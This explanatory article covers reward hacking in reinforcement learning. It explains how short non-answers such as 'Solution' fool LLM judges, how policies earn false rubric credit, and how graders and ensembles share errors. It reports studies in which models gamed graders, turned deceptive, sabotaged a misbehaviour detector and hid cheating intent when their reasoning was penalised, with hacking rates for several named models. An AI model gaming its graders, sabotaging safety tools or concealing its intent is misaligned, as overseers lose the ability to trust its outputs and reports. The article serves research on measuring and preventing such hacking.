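In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a flaw in language model judges that compare responses with a reference answer. They discovered it when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had begun to write responses of fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept marking these responses correct.

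The researchers then gave ten such empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, to several judges on five sets of questions. The table shows how often each judge accepted them, on average and for the worst combination of response and question set.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
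| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM, 7 billion | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The large Qwen model's judgments closely matched people's on ordinary responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A developer who checked the judge only on these responses would have seen no sign of a problem.

The researchers trained their own judge, Master-RM, on 160,000 graded examples plus 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence and labelled wrong. This almost eliminated the errors without making the judge less accurate on ordinary responses. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt also helped in maths, where it cut the large Qwen model's error rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. When the prompt included the question, the judge may have been solving the problem itself and comparing its own solution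 with the reference. On more general questions, leaving the question out cut the error rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

These judges are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may reject all ten responses. The same method could still expose other weaknesses, because a policy in training tries many more phrases than the researchers did.

### Graders that give credit too easily

A policy can exploit rubric graders in subtler ways. Besides falsely claiming compliance, which Kimi K2's stack checks for, it can learn to write text that comes close enough to meeting a criterion for the grader to accept it.

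In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured how reward hacking develops. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers against the same rubrics.

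The researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit. The false-credit columns show the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected, weighted by each criterion's importance.

| Training grader | Agreement with panel, medicine / science | False credits, medicine | False credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
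| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% / 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria, but by the end of the medical run almost two thirds of the new credits it gave were false. Training favors answers that exploit a grader's errors, so its average accuracy on ordinary answers understates the damage. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the score was still rising at the end of the run.

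The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 false credits and sorted the explanations into three types. The examples here are invented and use the landlord's letter about a £40 rent rise.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the grader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for part of a requirement | 36.0% | Apologises and explains the reason | An apology without a reason |
| Credit for something unstated | 34.6% | Says the other terms stay the same | A letter that mentions only the rent |
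| Too loose a match | 29.4% | States the new monthly rent | "Your rent will rise by £40" |

The strong grader gave about one seventh as many false credits as the weak one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that a second rubric grader would tend to make the same kinds of mistake, though not necessarily on the same answers.

### When the rubric itself is the problem

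A better grader can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three judges compare the medical model before and after training with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they worked without it.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on errors to avoid or on whether claims were true. This led the policy to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Amazon's team saw a milder form of this problem when it added optional criteria to its rubrics.

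The evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not train on rubrics with more weight on errors. They also ran each configuration only once. The reversal is still large, and a difference in judge strength can't explain it, because the same models judged both times.

Other researchers are trying to fix the rubrics or limit how far a policy can exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the policy can't keep optimising against the same list. It also tracks the full-rubric reward, because a method that merely slows learning would also appear to reduce hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases so they can tell exactly when the policy starts to exploit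 one. This is hard in ordinary training, where several unknown biases act at once.

### What a second grader adds

Suppose two graders each miss 10% of hacks, and a response earns its reward only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, a hack gets past both of them 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they miss exactly the same hacks, the figure is 10% and the second grader adds nothing. In general, when each grader misses a share $q$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

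$$q^2 + \rho\, q(1-q)$$

If each grader misses a fraction $q$ = 10% of hacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both graders miss the same 5.5% of hacks, so even a moderate correlation removes half of the benefit that an independent second grader would add.

Requiring both graders to approve an answer also rejects more good answers. If each wrongly rejects 5% of good answers and their errors are independent, together they reject 9.75%. Averaging the two scores avoids this, but an answer that exploits one grader still gets half the reward.

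The 1% figure also describes hacks before training. Only hacks that fool both graders earn the reward, so training makes them more common. Suppose each round of training doubles their odds relative to the other hacks. After ten rounds, the odds rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, and 91% of the remaining hacks fool both graders. A second grader therefore protects best when the policy rarely or never produces a hack that fools both, because training then has little or nothing to reinforce.

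Asking the same judge several times is a poor substitute for adding a second judge. If a judge accepts an empty answer 70% of the time, a majority vote over five independent attempts accepts it 84% of the time. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason before answering and took the majority of five verdicts. The large Qwen judge's average error rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

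### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same quality. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance. In this example the scores are invented and $\lambda$ is 0.5:

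| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hack that fools one model | 2.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The mean ranks the hack higher because one model overrates it so much, while the two cautious rules rank the honest answer higher. A single low score is a useful warning here because all five models estimate the same thing. The minimum has drawbacks when the scores measure different qualities, as the previous section explained.

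Coste and colleagues used a setup like Gao's, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and in some runs reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the two cautious rules prevented the gold score from falling, but the mean did not when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced the problem, and adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) eliminated it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

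Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five small language models with different seeds, then fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when one reward model picked the best of several responses, those fine-tuned from a different language model rated its choice much lower than those fine-tuned from the same one. Models with the same pretraining share errors that their test accuracy doesn't reveal. Both reward models in the experiment by Bai and colleagues had the same pretraining, which is another reason the experiment probably understated the hacking.

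Ensembles of separately pretrained models therefore worked better. On Reddit summaries, best-of-$n$ sampling with such an ensemble beat the starting model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning and 85.3% for an average single model. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons judged the summaries. Policies trained by reinforcement learning showed more hacking when a separate language model judged them than when the larger reward model did.

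Even the best ensembles did not stop the policies from overusing lists, doubling the length of summaries or leaving out numbers, because all five members rewarded these habits. An ensemble can detect a hack only when its members disagree, and they may all be wrong in the same way about text unlike anything in their training data. Pretraining several networks also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, such as one network with several output layers, but Eisenstein's evidence suggests that members that share so much should also share more errors.

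A scorer that examines something different, like the code checks in the checklist study, may add more than another copy of the same scorer. The judges without a rubric detected the padding and false claims that the rubric had encouraged. But neither Mahmoud nor Gabor and colleagues trained a policy against their extra judges, so their results don't show whether these judges would still detect hacks once a policy had learned to satisfy them.

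For that reason, developers may do better to keep a scorer out of the reward and use it to decide when to stop. They could have used the panel to stop the weak-grader runs near their peak. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that takes less compute. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood stopped rising within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the problem was not visible in the training grader's own scores.

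### When cheating spreads

In November 2025 Anthropic published evidence that learning to hack rewards in coding tasks can also change a model's behaviour outside coding. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and without being trained to, it also began to deceive people, consider harmful goals and cooperate with imaginary criminals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a deliberately weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour.

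Later training on human preferences only partly fixed this. The model behaved well in chat but not in programming tasks. One likely reason is that preference training mostly rewards good conversation, so it had little effect on how the model acted when writing code. A safety scorer added later can therefore leave a problem in place on tasks its prompts don't cover, and make the model look safe to anyone who tests it by chatting.

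Telling the model during training that it was allowed to exploit the reward greatly reduced the deception and sabotage, while strict warnings against exploiting it made them worse. Anthropic's explanation is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing. The permission doesn't fix the scorer, so the model can still learn to exploit it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses the technique.

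Because of the hints, the study doesn't show how often ordinary training would have this effect. A smaller forum study, *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, offers some support. Models fine-tuned on fairly harmless hacks became more willing to use hacks that caused serious harm or evaded oversight. The forum study cautions that the models may have noticed they were being tested.

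Another possible layer is a grader that reads the model's reasoning and penalises any plan to cheat. However, OpenAI has found that penalising a model's visible reasoning can make it hide its intent and keep cheating. The company says it therefore does not show this reasoning to the graders used in training.

### Hacking rates in finished models

The most recent comparison of models comes from Gray Swan, an AI security company, which published its results on 1 December 2026, according to the Albanian news report *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. It measured how often models hacked the scoring in 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, gives these rates:

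| Model | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions. Differences this large are unlikely to be noise, but the exact rates depend on the scenarios. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tested 13 earlier models from four developers, found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for one of DeepSeek's R1 models. In *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a test with four scenarios, small changes to the prompt strongly affected how often OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated. A low rate is also weak evidence that a model has few other weaknesses. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* points out that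 Google's Gemini 4 models did best in Gray Swan's test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a prompt.

Gray Swan tests finished models, so its figures don't show whether reward design caused the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. One developer may have used better scorers or combined them differently, but it may also have removed more loopholes from its training tasks or later trained the model not to cheat.
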